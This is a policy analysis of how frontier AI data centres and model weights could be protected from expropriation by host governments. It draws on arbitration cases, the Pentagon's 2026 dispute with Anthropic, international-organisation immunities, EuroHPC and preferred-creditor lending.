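Three arbitrators usually hear a claim, one chosen by each side and a third as chair. They may follow the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, whose awards national courts can't review. They can order a state to return property, but the ICSID convention requires other countries to enforce only the payments an award orders.

If the state doesn't pay, the owner has to find state property in a country whose courts will help seize it. Embassies, warships and most central-bank reserves are immune, which leaves mainly commercial property, such as shares in a state company.

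| Dispute | Taking | Award, judgment or settlement | Amount | What the owner had received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos shareholders v. Russia | 2003–07 | July 2014 | $50 billion | Nothing by October 2025, after 11 years |
| Repsol and Argentina (YPF) | 2012 | Settlement in 2014 | $5 billion | Bonds, the same year |
| Other YPF shareholders v. Argentina | 2012 | September 2023 | $16.1 billion | Nothing by October 2025, after 2 years |
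| Crystallex v. Venezuela | 2011 | April 2016 | $1.2 billion plus interest | Part payment by November 2025, after 9½ years |
| Stati v. Kazakhstan | 2010 | December 2013 | About $0.5 billion | Settlement in 2024, after more than 10 years |

Russia broke up the oil company Yukos through tax claims and forced sales. Arbitrators in The Hague valued the shareholders' losses at $66.7 billion but awarded a quarter less because Yukos had abused tax rules. A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, an appeal court restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then, interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion. To collect it, the shareholders still had to find Russian assets to seize.

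When Argentina privatised the oil company YPF in 1993, the company's bylaws promised that anyone who later took control, including the state, would offer to buy out the other shareholders. In 2012 Argentina took 51% of YPF from the Spanish company Repsol and made no offer to the rest. Two of the other shareholders could sue in New York because YPF's shares traded there, and they won $16.1 billion. In June 2025 the judge also ordered Argentina to hand over its 51% stake, but the appeals court suspended that order. The court heard Argentina's appeal against the whole judgment in October 2025, so the $16.1 billion is best treated as a contested claim. An AI developer could put a similar promise in its charter, but it would face the objection Argentina raised, that a law of expropriation overrides a company's bylaws.

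Repsol was paid much sooner. It had started several lawsuits, but Argentina also wanted foreign partners to develop its shale fields, and few would come while the dispute lasted. In the seizure test's terms, F probably helped Repsol as much as E did.

Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, lost its contract for a Venezuelan gold deposit. Venezuela paid it several hundred million dollars under a settlement and then stopped. Crystallex persuaded a court in Delaware that Venezuela's state oil company was so closely tied to the government that its property could be taken to pay the government's debts. That property included the parent company of Citgo, an American refiner. In November 2025 the court approved the sale of the parent company to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott, for about $5.9 billion. Registered claims came to around $19 billion, and Crystallex was first in line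 to be paid. The sale still needed a licence from the US Treasury, so even a creditor that had won in court depended on US policy towards Venezuela.

The table makes the record look worse than it is, because it lists notorious cases and governments that pay quietly attract less attention. It does show that a determined government can hold out for ten years, which is longer than the useful life of an AI chip.

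### Control without ownership

A government that wants computing power or influence over a model can often get it without taking title, in which case most of these protections are never triggered. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before all others. If the Pentagon placed such an order for 90% of a data centre's computing time for two years, the operator would have to delay work for its private customers, and the Act would shield it from their claims for breach of contract. The government would pay for the time, and the owner would keep the building but could hardly use it. Bostrom adds that officials can use the Act to make companies disclose what their technology can do and, in extreme cases, to control prices. Congress wrote the Act with steel and munitions in mind and has to renew most of it periodically. It is doubtful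 whether the Act could force a developer to hand over weights or retrain a model.

Bostrom points out that the US government already controls its arms makers closely while owning almost none of their shares. It is their main customer, stations staff in their plants and decides which foreigners may see their technology. The companies defend themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. AI companies employ fewer people for their size and may be blamed for job losses, so he expects them to be easier targets.

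Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows how much pressure a customer can apply. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more often applied to companies from hostile countries. Contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in military work.

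The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, with opposite results. In August a judge in California called the designation under one statute "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first statute requires a bad motive on the company's part and that the majority found no such requirement in the second. The judges also rejected Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment claims. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they had no reason to doubt the company's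 "noble intentions" but considered it enough that it could build restrictions into Claude that might stop Claude from performing military tasks.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

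In this dispute, the Pentagon was using its buying power to change the terms on which a company offers its model, which is part of what a government would hope to gain by owning one. Nothing in the dispute was a taking in the ordinary sense, because nobody owns a future government contract and Anthropic could still sell to civilian agencies and everyone else.

In the second, broader dispute, Anthropic received an order on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Officials believed that someone had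 found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses it had seen were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, adds that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. The government's action could therefore have been a hurried response to a security report or a second attempt to hold back a model that officials already disliked.

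The Commerce Department's order had a new legal basis. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, notes that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with staff in Canada sued, claiming that the order went beyond what the law allowed.

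On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, before any court had to settle the matter. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Sam Altman accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

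Foreign users fared worst. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Investment treaties could not have helped most of them, because buying access to a model does not count as an investment.

### Signs of creeping expropriation

Every government regulates, so investors need a way to tell ordinary regulation from gradual expropriation. American courts and many recent treaties use similar criteria: how much value the owner has lost, whether the measure upset expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and what kind of measure it was. These criteria work best after the fact. The warning signs below can appear earlier, and they are stronger evidence together than alone.

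| Sign | Yukos, 2003–07 | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The measure singles out one company | Yes | Yes, though OpenAI received a similar request |
| The legal basis is new or stretched | Yes, in the tax claims | Yes, in the definition of an export |
| The owner has no workable way to comply | Yes, the state froze assets Yukos needed to pay | Only by disabling the models for everyone |
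| Each measure leads to a harsher one | Yes, from tax bills to forced sale to bankruptcy | No, the controls eased within 18 days |
| Relief depends on lasting concessions | No relief was on offer | Yes, cooperation on future releases |
| The state or a favoured firm gets the asset | Yes, the state oil company Rosneft | No |

The last sign is the most telling. In December 2004 the Russian state auctioned Yukos's main production company to an unknown firm registered weeks earlier, and Rosneft bought that firm within days. After that, few people outside Russia believed the dispute was about tax. Nothing comparable happened to Anthropic, and an investor who called the June order expropriation would be exaggerating. But the concession on future releases is worth watching, because it outlasts the order that produced it, and a government that has obtained one concession could ask for more at the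 next release.

Owners have difficulty using the law against this kind of sequence because they have to decide when to sue. A claim after the first step is premature, and by the last step the company may have no money for lawyers. An international arrangement could reduce the problem by listing in advance the actions that trigger it, such as an order that reserves more than half of a site's capacity for the state, or officials withholding a licence for over 90 days without giving reasons.

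### What law changes for the three hosts

In the invented figures used earlier, the borrowing host gains by seizing if only the cloud company leaves and the host expects to pay $100 million (E). It would stop gaining if E rose above $130 million. An arbitration award of $250 million, paid at once, would easily exceed that. But if the government expects to delay payment for ten years, while the debt grows at 4% a year and its own borrowing costs 12%, the award is equivalent to paying about $119 million today. If it also sees an even chance of never paying, E falls to about $60 million and it seizes. A treaty therefore helps here only if the owner can collect quickly, and a poor country may have little property abroad that the owner could collect.

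The rich importing host has more to lose in foreign courts. In 2017, creditors of Kazakhstan froze about $22 billion of its national investment fund over an award of half a billion dollars. Courts later released most of the money, but the pressure contributed to a settlement. In the example, with E at $1 billion, this host seizes the data centre if it can keep 80% of its value. It would refrain if E rose above $8.5 billion, so a $10 billion award that it expected to pay would deter it. But if the treaty has a security exception that the state can invoke on its own judgment, E may hardly rise.

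For the developer's home state, E would have to rise from $500 billion to more than $800 billion. The Fifth Amendment could raise it that far if the companies' market value were high enough and the courts enforced the amendment against the government. Foreign courts are unlikely to add much, because American government property abroad is mostly immune and few countries would want to seize the rest. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay little or nothing for export orders, purchasing bans and conditions on a release. These measures raise T and so make a seizure less attractive, but the shareholders' company would then need official approval for its most important decisions.

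## Spreading ownership among states, international bodies and private investors

When a government seizes a data centre owned by a single foreign company, the loss falls mainly on that company's shareholders and lenders. Shared ownership spreads the loss to others, some of whom have powers or legal protections that the company lacks. Shareholders who live in the host state can vote and lobby, a foreign government that owns a stake can retaliate, and treaties forbid states from seizing the property of certain international organisations.

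### Private shareholders and sovereign funds

Bostrom's open global investment model would protect AI developers mainly through wide private ownership. This is not far from the present situation, in which anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, and sovereign wealth funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own small stakes in private American developers. Under the model, investors everywhere, including rival governments, could buy stakes in the leading developers, and the host government would promise to respect investors' property.

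In Bostrom's main example, an American company called AGI Corp sells its shares on the stock market. Class A, B and C shares all carry a right to profits, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share respectively. Anyone could buy class A shares. Only citizens of countries that accept an agreed framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C, and the company might reserve class C for founders and other key parties. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20% for any one country. Bostrom also hopes that charities with a duty to humanity as a whole would own a significant part of the company.

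He offers these numbers only as an illustration, but they would greatly concentrate control. If 80% of the shares were class A, 19% class B and 1% class C, class C would have about 79% of the votes and class A about 6%. A country that held half of class C would own 0.5% of the company, far below the 20% limit, but control 39% of the votes. The limit would therefore have to apply to votes as well as shares.

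The host government would still regulate AGI Corp. In one version of the model, it would also help the company stay ahead by subsidising it, restricting competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. In another version, several companies would compete, as they do now. Bostrom does not favour either version, but several companies seem safer from seizure than one, because a government that seized one would still face competition from the others.

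American leaders would promise at the start, and repeat from time to time, that they will not nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like these promises in laws and treaties but thinks informal ones are better than nothing. A later president could break an informal promise with few consequences, but shareholders might still be able to use it in court as evidence of what they could reasonably expect.

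The main deterrent in the model is that influential people would lose money from a seizure. If the US government seized AGI Corp and paid shareholders half the market price, a state teachers' pension fund with $10 billion of the shares would lose $5 billion, and its trustees would have strong reason to fight the plan in Congress. A fund manager in London could press the British government to object. Bostrom compares this with multinationals that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build infrastructure in countries where the law is uncertain.

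This pressure weakens as compensation improves. Shareholders who receive the full market price lose little, unless they expected the company to become far more valuable, and some would be glad to sell. Wide shareholding therefore protects better against a seizure below market price than against one with full compensation, which the Fifth Amendment allows. Many owners would also be slow to act. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. They invest for millions of savers, few of whom have enough money in any one company to start a political campaign over it.

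The historical evidence on whether having many small shareholders deters nationalisation is mixed. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government sold half of British Telecom, and more than two million people bought shares. The Labour Party at first wanted to take the company back but had given up the idea by the time it returned to office in 1997. The cost of buying it back may have mattered as much as the shareholders did. Northern Rock had well over 100,000 small shareholders, but they could not prevent its nationalisation.

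Russia's seizure of Yukos suggests that a company bringing in foreign owners is most exposed to seizure between announcing the plan and completing it. In 2003 Yukos was discussing the sale of a large stake to ExxonMobil or Chevron when the authorities arrested its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. An American partner might have protected the company, but the prospect of one may have made the Kremlin act sooner.

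Public resentment could also undo the effect of influential shareholders. Bostrom measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, compared with 0.96 for an AI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. His model is less unequal than nationalisation by this measure, but voters who own no shares are unlikely to defend it for that reason. He therefore suggests that states, pension funds or even a United Nations body should hold some of the shares, and that the company should give away some of its models and tools.

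American law would have to change before rival powers could take part fully. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreigners from buying a controlling stake, and sometimes a large minority stake. It can also limit a foreign investor's votes and access to information. An investor without votes would still lose money in a seizure, so some of the deterrent would remain. But Bostrom also hopes that rivals would race less hard if they had a share in control, and investors without votes would not have one.

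### Property of international organisations

The World Bank's founding treaty protects the bank's property much more strongly than investment treaties protect a company's. It makes the bank's assets "immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation, or any other form of seizure", whether the executive or the legislature orders it. Members may not expropriate the bank even if they pay compensation. The quotation comes from a 1944 print held by the National Library of New Zealand, and the clause remains in the version amended in 2012, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*. The treaty also frees the bank's assets from restrictions and controls as far as its operations require, which would cover some forms of creeping expropriation.

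The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has the same immunity from seizure. Malawi has copied the IFC's immunity clause into a schedule to its own law, according to MalawiLII.

The charter of the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based bank for central banks, makes the bank's property and the deposits it holds "immune in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and similar measures (Bank for International Settlements, 1930). Switzerland granted the charter under a treaty with six other governments and promised not to repeal or amend it without their agreement. An arbitral tribunal hears any dispute between Switzerland and the bank. Other states, including China in 1997, later accepted the bank's immunities (UK Parliament, *Protocol regarding the Immunities of the Bank of International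 Settlements*, 1936).

In March 1939 these immunities helped Germany seize Czechoslovak gold held in London. Germany had just occupied Prague, and it forced the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank to order the transfer of 23 tonnes of gold that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) held for them. The BIS carried out the order, and the British government concluded, after taking legal advice, that the BIS's immunities prevented it from intervening. The immunities did not protect the gold from a government that controlled the people entitled to give instructions. An organisation that owned model weights would have the same weakness if a host state could force its staff to release them.

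The EU's protocol on privileges exempts the EU's buildings from "search, requisition, confiscation or expropriation" (European Union, 2012). A member state needs permission from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, before it can impose any legal or administrative constraint on the EU's other property.

Slovenia broke the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities in 2016, when its police seized documents and computer equipment from the country's central bank during a criminal investigation. Some of the documents belonged to the archives of the European Central Bank, which the protocol makes inviolable. The Court of Justice ruled against Slovenia, but only in December 2020, more than four years after the seizure. The ruling is still encouraging for protecting model weights, because it covered files that an EU body kept on someone else's premises, and weights owned by an international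 organisation might count as part of its archives.

Designers of an AI arrangement would also have to deal with two gaps in these immunities. First, the immunities cover only what the organisation itself owns. If the IFC bought 10% of a data centre company, its shares would be immune, but the building and chips would not, because they would still belong to the company. To protect the chips or the weights, the organisation would have to own them directly. Second, members can leave. A state can withdraw from the World Bank by written notice, which takes effect the day the bank receives it. A treaty for AI assets should therefore keep the immunity in force for several years after a member withdraws.

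### Lawsuits after *Jam v. IFC*

An organisation can be immune from seizure and still face lawsuits. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), Indian fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington over damage from a coal power plant in Gujarat that the IFC had helped finance with a $450 million loan. An American statute of 1945 gives international organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments were almost completely immune at the time, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over commercial activity. The IFC argued that its immunity had stayed at the 1945 level. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one, holding that the immunity follows the rules that currently apply to foreign governments.

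The villagers lost anyway, because the lower courts decided that their claim was mainly about conduct in India. An organisation that rented out AI chips in the United States would have a weaker claim to immunity, since it would be doing business there. Customers could sue it over contracts, and authors over the data used to train its models. The Supreme Court pointed out that an organisation's charter can give it more immunity than the 1945 statute does, so the founders of a new organisation could write broader immunity into its charter. The president can also withdraw the statute's immunities by executive order, which is another reason to put them in a treaty.

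Lawsuits could also provide a route to seizure. Under terms published by Overheid.nl (1965), the Dutch government's website, creditors can attach the IFC's property once a court has given final judgment against it, but not before. A host state that controlled its judges could therefore encourage a private claim, let a court award an enormous sum, and allow the winner to take the chips as payment. The same terms bar member states, and anyone acting for them or deriving a claim from them, from suing. That would stop a host from presenting a huge tax bill, as Russia did to Yukos, but it wouldn't stop a local company from suing over its own complaint.

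### EuroHPC's supercomputers

The nearest existing case to international ownership of AI assets is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and places them in member states. The regulation that the European Union adopted in 2021 set these terms:

| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU pays of the purchase price | Most computing time the EU gets | What can happen to ownership later |
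|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | Joint Undertaking | 50% | 50% | After five years, it may transfer the machine to the operator, sell it or scrap it |
| Mid-range | Joint Undertaking and the host's public authorities | 35% | 35% | Its part passes to the operator once the machine has fully depreciated |
| Industrial | Joint Undertaking, alone or with private partners | 35% | 35% | After four years, it may transfer the machine to the partners, sell it or scrap it |

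A local operator, such as a national computing centre, runs the machine. Before the purchase, it signs a hosting agreement with the Joint Undertaking. The agreement covers the quality of service, the running costs, the EU's computing time, yearly audits and the terms on which ownership may later pass to the operator. EU law governs the agreement, the host state's law fills any gaps, and disputes go to the Court of Justice. The regulation does not include seizure by the host state among the dozen subjects that the agreement must cover.

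The host state would still need permission from the EU's Court of Justice to seize a machine that EuroHPC owns, since EU regulations normally extend the protocol on privileges to joint undertakings. The stronger exemption for EU buildings would not apply, because the machine is in the operator's building.

No host state is known to have tried to seize one of these machines, but that is weak evidence that the immunity works, because hosts have other reasons not to try. The host gets at least half of the computing time, its operator may own the machine in a few years, and it depends on the EU for much else. The machines are also small for frontier AI. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 AI chips, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. That is roughly one seven-hundredth of the world capacity that Stanford HAI counted.

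EuroHPC's rules also give the EU something like an agreed right of requisition. On request, the EU gets direct access to the machines for emergencies and for uses it considers essential to its security and defence. An arrangement for AI could offer the host state a similar right. That would raise T, what the host gets without seizing, when it would be most tempted to seize.

In January 2026 the EU extended the scheme to "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to develop and run very large models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires the company that signs the hosting agreement to have its headquarters in the EU and owners established there. The regulation also creates a legal basis for the EU to own a share of the computing time, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). A right to computing time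 is probably easier to override than title to the machine, since a host that took over the site could claim that it had only broken a contract. The hosting agreement could address this explicitly, but member states had not yet seen a draft that month, according to a statement filed with the Council of the European Union (2026).

### Stakes held by foreign governments

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Around €210 billion of this was in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments. The immunity that protects central bank reserves from creditors did not prevent the freeze, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to freezes ordered by governments rather than courts.

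European governments have since gone further without taking ownership of Russia's frozen assets. As Russia's bonds matured, cash built up at Euroclear, which earned several billion euros a year by reinvesting it. In May 2024 the EU decided to send nearly all of these profits to Ukraine, arguing that they belonged to Euroclear, not Russia. The G7 countries then used the expected profits to back $50 billion of loans to Ukraine. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, so that one member state could no longer end it by blocking its six-monthly renewal. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on a plan to lend Ukraine the frozen money itself, and decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Belgium had resisted the plan because it feared having to repay Russia if it lost in court.

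Russia therefore still owned its reserves almost four years into the war, but could not use them. A government that buys a stake in an AI company wants votes, dividends and perhaps access to the models. A freeze would block all of these, even though the government would still legally own its stake, and the company would go on working for the host. Governments sometimes take ownership of frozen assets too. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush confiscated about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state funds that were already frozen.

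Shares in a company also have less legal protection than reserves. Creditors with unpaid awards against the foreign government could ask a court for its shares, as Kazakhstan's creditors did with its national investment fund. An AI company that sells a stake to a state with many unpaid debts could be drawn into those disputes.

Foreign governments can defend their property in ways that pension funds cannot. Russia blocked Western investors' money in special accounts, and in July 2023 it put the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under state management. European leaders did not confiscate Russia's reserves, partly because they feared further retaliation and partly because some worried that confiscation would drive other central banks away from the euro. A foreign government's stake is safest when that government controls something the host values and the two are on reasonable terms.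 Russia had only the first advantage, and its reserves have stayed frozen.

### Whether more nationalities mean less protection

The political scientist Rachel Wellhausen argues in *The Shield of Nationality* (2015) that investors from many countries can be less safe than investors from one. Companies from the same country share an embassy and often an investment treaty. When a government breaks a contract with one of them, the others take it as a warning, so they complain together and hold back new investment. Companies from other countries may think the dispute doesn't affect them, or see a chance to take over the business. A government with investors of many nationalities can therefore break a contract with one group and keep investment from the rest.

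Wellhausen supports this with interviews in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania, and with statistics showing that arbitration claims are more common where foreign investment comes from a wider mix of countries. These claims are an imperfect measure because they leave out investors who settle quietly or have no treaty to sue under. A country with investors from many places may also have more investors who are able to sue. Breach of contract, the kind of dispute she studies, is common. In a World Bank Group survey cited by Jensen and colleagues, 37% of executives said a government had broken a contract with their company in the previous three years, while 9% reported an expropriation.

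Her argument applies fully to a host with five data centres, each owned by a company from a different country. If the government seizes the American one, the Japanese company loses nothing and may gain customers. The argument applies only partly when investors from five countries own one data centre together, since they all lose from the same seizure. Even then, each owner's government can leave it to the others to oppose the seizure. Suppose that foreigners own 40% of a $5 billion data centre and that a serious diplomatic campaign costs a government $300 million. If all the foreign owners come from one country, that country stands to lose $2 billion, so the campaign is worthwhile. If they come from eight countries with 5% each, each country stands to lose $250 million, so none has reason to act alone.

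Joint ownership failed to protect the Sakhalin-2 gas project in Russia. Shell and two Japanese companies, Mitsui and Mitsubishi, owned it in 2006, when officials threatened to withdraw its environmental permits. Each company sold half of its shares to the state company Gazprom, and none of their governments prevented the sale.

Owners could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which government will lead the response and how the others will share the cost. They could also copy a clause from large bank loans that requires any lender receiving more than its share of a repayment to share the excess with the others. A host state then could not buy off the most powerful owner and leave the rest with nothing.

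Local partners are another possible defence. Witold Henisz, in *The Institutional Environment for Multinational Investment* (2000), studied 3,389 foreign manufacturing operations by 461 companies in 112 countries. He argues that a local partner can protect a foreign company because it knows the government and can influence it. But the partner can also use that influence to turn the government against the foreign company and take its share. Joint ventures offered less protection where a company had more to fear from its partner, for example because the partner could copy its technology. His data show how companies chose to invest, so they are better evidence of what managers believed than of how often local partners prevented a seizure.

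A frontier developer's technology is easy to copy, so a local partner with access to the weights could be more dangerous than the government. Partners can also lose their influence. In the 1990s, foreign power companies in Indonesia gave shares to relatives and associates of President Suharto. After he fell in 1998, the state electricity company refused to honour their contracts, and the partners' involvement became an argument against the foreign owners.

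Customers and suppliers may be more reliable allies. Leslie Johns and Wellhausen, in *Under One Roof* (2016), argue that companies that trade with each other inside the host country defend each other's property, because a seizure from one disrupts the others' business. They support this with arbitration data from many countries and evidence on companies in Russia and Azerbaijan. A data centre that served the host's banks, hospitals and phone companies would have such allies. But these customers would object only if they expected the service to get worse. If the government could run the data centre just as well and promised lower prices, they might support the seizure.

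On this evidence, the number of nationalities matters less than whether the owners have influence and whether local businesses depend on them. Large owners from two or three countries that the host needs, together with many local customers, would probably deter a seizure better than small shareholders from forty countries.

### When the host owns a share

The local partner is sometimes the host state or a company with close ties to it. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, which is building a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other American companies. Giving the host state a share can deter seizure, because a government that disrupts the data centre also damages its own stake.

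The seizure test can estimate how large this share has to be. Let h be the host's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose that it gives the host the same fraction of V, that T falls in proportion to what other investors still own, and that the host would compensate only those investors. It then gains by seizing the rest when

qV − (1 − h)E − F − P > hV + (1 − h)T

The gain disappears once h reaches (qV − E − F − P − T) ÷ (V − E − T). For the three invented hosts, in the versions where each gains by seizing, the results are:

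| | Borrowing host | Rich importing host | Developer's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of seizing if the host owns nothing | $30 million | $7.5 billion | $300 billion |
| Host's share at which the advantage disappears | 10% | 50% | 27% |

The borrowing host needs only a small share, because it would run the data centre badly and lose half its value. International ownership would also help, since the cost of seizing has to rise by only $30 million. A government that depends on an organisation's goodwill could easily lose that much by seizing the organisation's chips. Private owners of many nationalities might not impose even that loss if each waited for another to act.

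The rich importing host stops gaining from seizure only when it owns half of the company, and by then it may control it. With a controlling share, it could appoint the managers, reserve most of the capacity for itself and order copies of the weights without seizing anything. The other owners would have to rely on company law in the host's courts. They could ask for a veto over changing the operator, increasing the capacity reserved for the state and copying the weights, with disputes going to arbitration abroad. A better solution may be to separate use from control, as EuroHPC does with its high-end machines. The host gets at least half of the computing time, but the Joint Undertaking owns the machine.

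On the invented figures, if the developer's home government held the 5% stake that Altman reportedly suggested, it would still gain $245 billion by seizing the assets. Holding half of the shares, as in Sanders's bill, would remove that gain. Both results assume that a stake gives the government a matching share of V, including the military value. A passive stake like the one in Intel brings only money, so it would deter much less.

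Foreign and international owners add little protection against the US government. Congress could override an international organisation's immunity, as it could any other treaty obligation, and the president could freeze a rival government's shares. American shareholders have more influence because they vote for and donate to the politicians who would decide on a seizure. Opening ownership to the world, as Bostrom's model does, makes the arrangement fairer, but most of the protection against seizure would come from shares that Americans own. If the US government held the controlling share, the other shareholders could expect dividends but little say over what the company builds.

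## Lending through multilateral banks and the preferred-creditor rule

Governments that borrow from multilateral development banks try very hard to keep repaying them, so these banks can influence a government without owning anything on its territory. Under a practice called preferred creditor status, a government in financial trouble repays certain lenders before all others, chiefly the World Bank, the large regional development banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This practice might help protect frontier AI, because a government that would default on everyone else before defaulting on the World Bank might also leave alone a data centre that the World Bank had helped to finance.

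### How a government pays some lenders first

Suppose a government owes $4 billion to multilateral lenders and $16 billion to bondholders, commercial banks and other governments. It runs short of foreign currency and stops paying the bondholders and commercial banks, but keeps paying the World Bank and the IMF on time. In later negotiations, its creditors agree that it can afford to repay only $14 billion of the $20 billion. If every creditor shared the $6 billion loss in proportion to its claim, each would lose 30%. Since the multilateral lenders lose nothing, the others lose 37.5% of their claims.

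Governments can't go bankrupt in the way that companies can, so no judge ranks their debts. *Preferred creditor treatment and multilateral development banks' mobilisation agenda* (Humphrey, Pudussery and Dahan, 2026) therefore describes preferred-creditor treatment as a practice with two parts. The borrower chooses to pay multilateral lenders first, and the other creditors accept that these lenders will not share the losses. The Paris Club, a group of 22 creditor governments, normally exempts multilateral loans when it asks all creditors for comparable relief.

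The practice emerged in the 1970s and became firmer in the debt crises of the 1980s. In 1988 the IMF's board asked members to treat the Fund as a preferred creditor "within the limits of their laws". The World Bank's founders do not seem to have planned this status, since the bank's articles allow it to ease the terms for a government in difficulty. Two later lenders, the European Stability Mechanism (the euro area's rescue fund) and the East African Development Bank, do claim the status in their charters. These clauses bind the member states that signed them but not the bondholders who would bear the extra loss.

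### Why governments keep repaying

The simplest reason borrowers honor the preferred-creditor rule is that they need the next loan. Multilateral banks lend more cheaply than the market does, and they lend in crises when nobody else will. A country that defaults on one major multilateral bank is unlikely to get new loans from the others or from the IMF until it clears the arrears, although the banks have no formal agreement to act together. Borrowers are also members and part-owners of the banks, so a default damages their standing with the other members.

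In *The foundations and principles for Preferred Creditor Status in sovereign debt*, Guzman, Mohieldin and colleagues (2026) explain why the other creditors tolerate this. They compare it with corporate bankruptcy, where new lenders get repaid first because otherwise nobody would lend to a failing company. A country that receives emergency finance may avoid a deeper slump and repay more of its older debts. This argument holds only if the preferred lenders provide new money, and Guzman and colleagues warn that a lender with unconditional protection might lend recklessly.

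Cordella and Powell (2019), in *Preferred and Non-Preferred Creditors*, built a model to show how the practice could last without a court to enforce it. In the model, a country needs an emergency loan in the first year with probability n. After each year with an emergency, it has the same chance of needing another loan the next year, until a year passes without one. A loan of size L is worth aL − L²/2 to the country, so each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Repaying a dollar lowers the country's payoff by 1 in easy times and by k, greater than 1, in hard times. Times are easy with probability g.

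A country that defaults in hard times saves kL but loses its access to multilateral loans. It therefore repays only if

n/(1 − n) × [aL − L²/2 − L(g + (1 − g)k)] ≥ kL

The fraction n/(1 − n) is the number of further emergencies that the country can expect, and the term in square brackets is the net benefit of a loan in each one. With the values in Cordella and Powell's simulations (a = 8, g = 0.6, k = 3.25), a multilateral lender cannot lend safely if n is below about 35%, because a country that expects to need help so rarely has too little to lose by defaulting. The lender can safely lend 2.45 units if n is 40%, and 5.7 units if n is 50%.

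The practice also fails if n is above about 80%, because the country then values its access to credit so highly that private lenders can offer the same cheap, safe loan. The country could default on the multilateral lender and borrow from the market instead, so it has little reason to repay it. Private lenders also raise the lower threshold, because they give the country an alternative.

In the model, a multilateral lender keeps its preferred-creditor status by committing to lend only as much as the country will want to repay even in hard times, and to refuse new loans until the country clears its arrears. Cordella and Powell offer thin evidence for the model. Among a group of emerging countries between 1970 and 2007, those more likely to have IMF loans outstanding also tended to borrow more from the IMF relative to the size of their economies. But the model fits the pattern of which countries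 default on multilateral banks quite well.

### How much safer multilateral loans are

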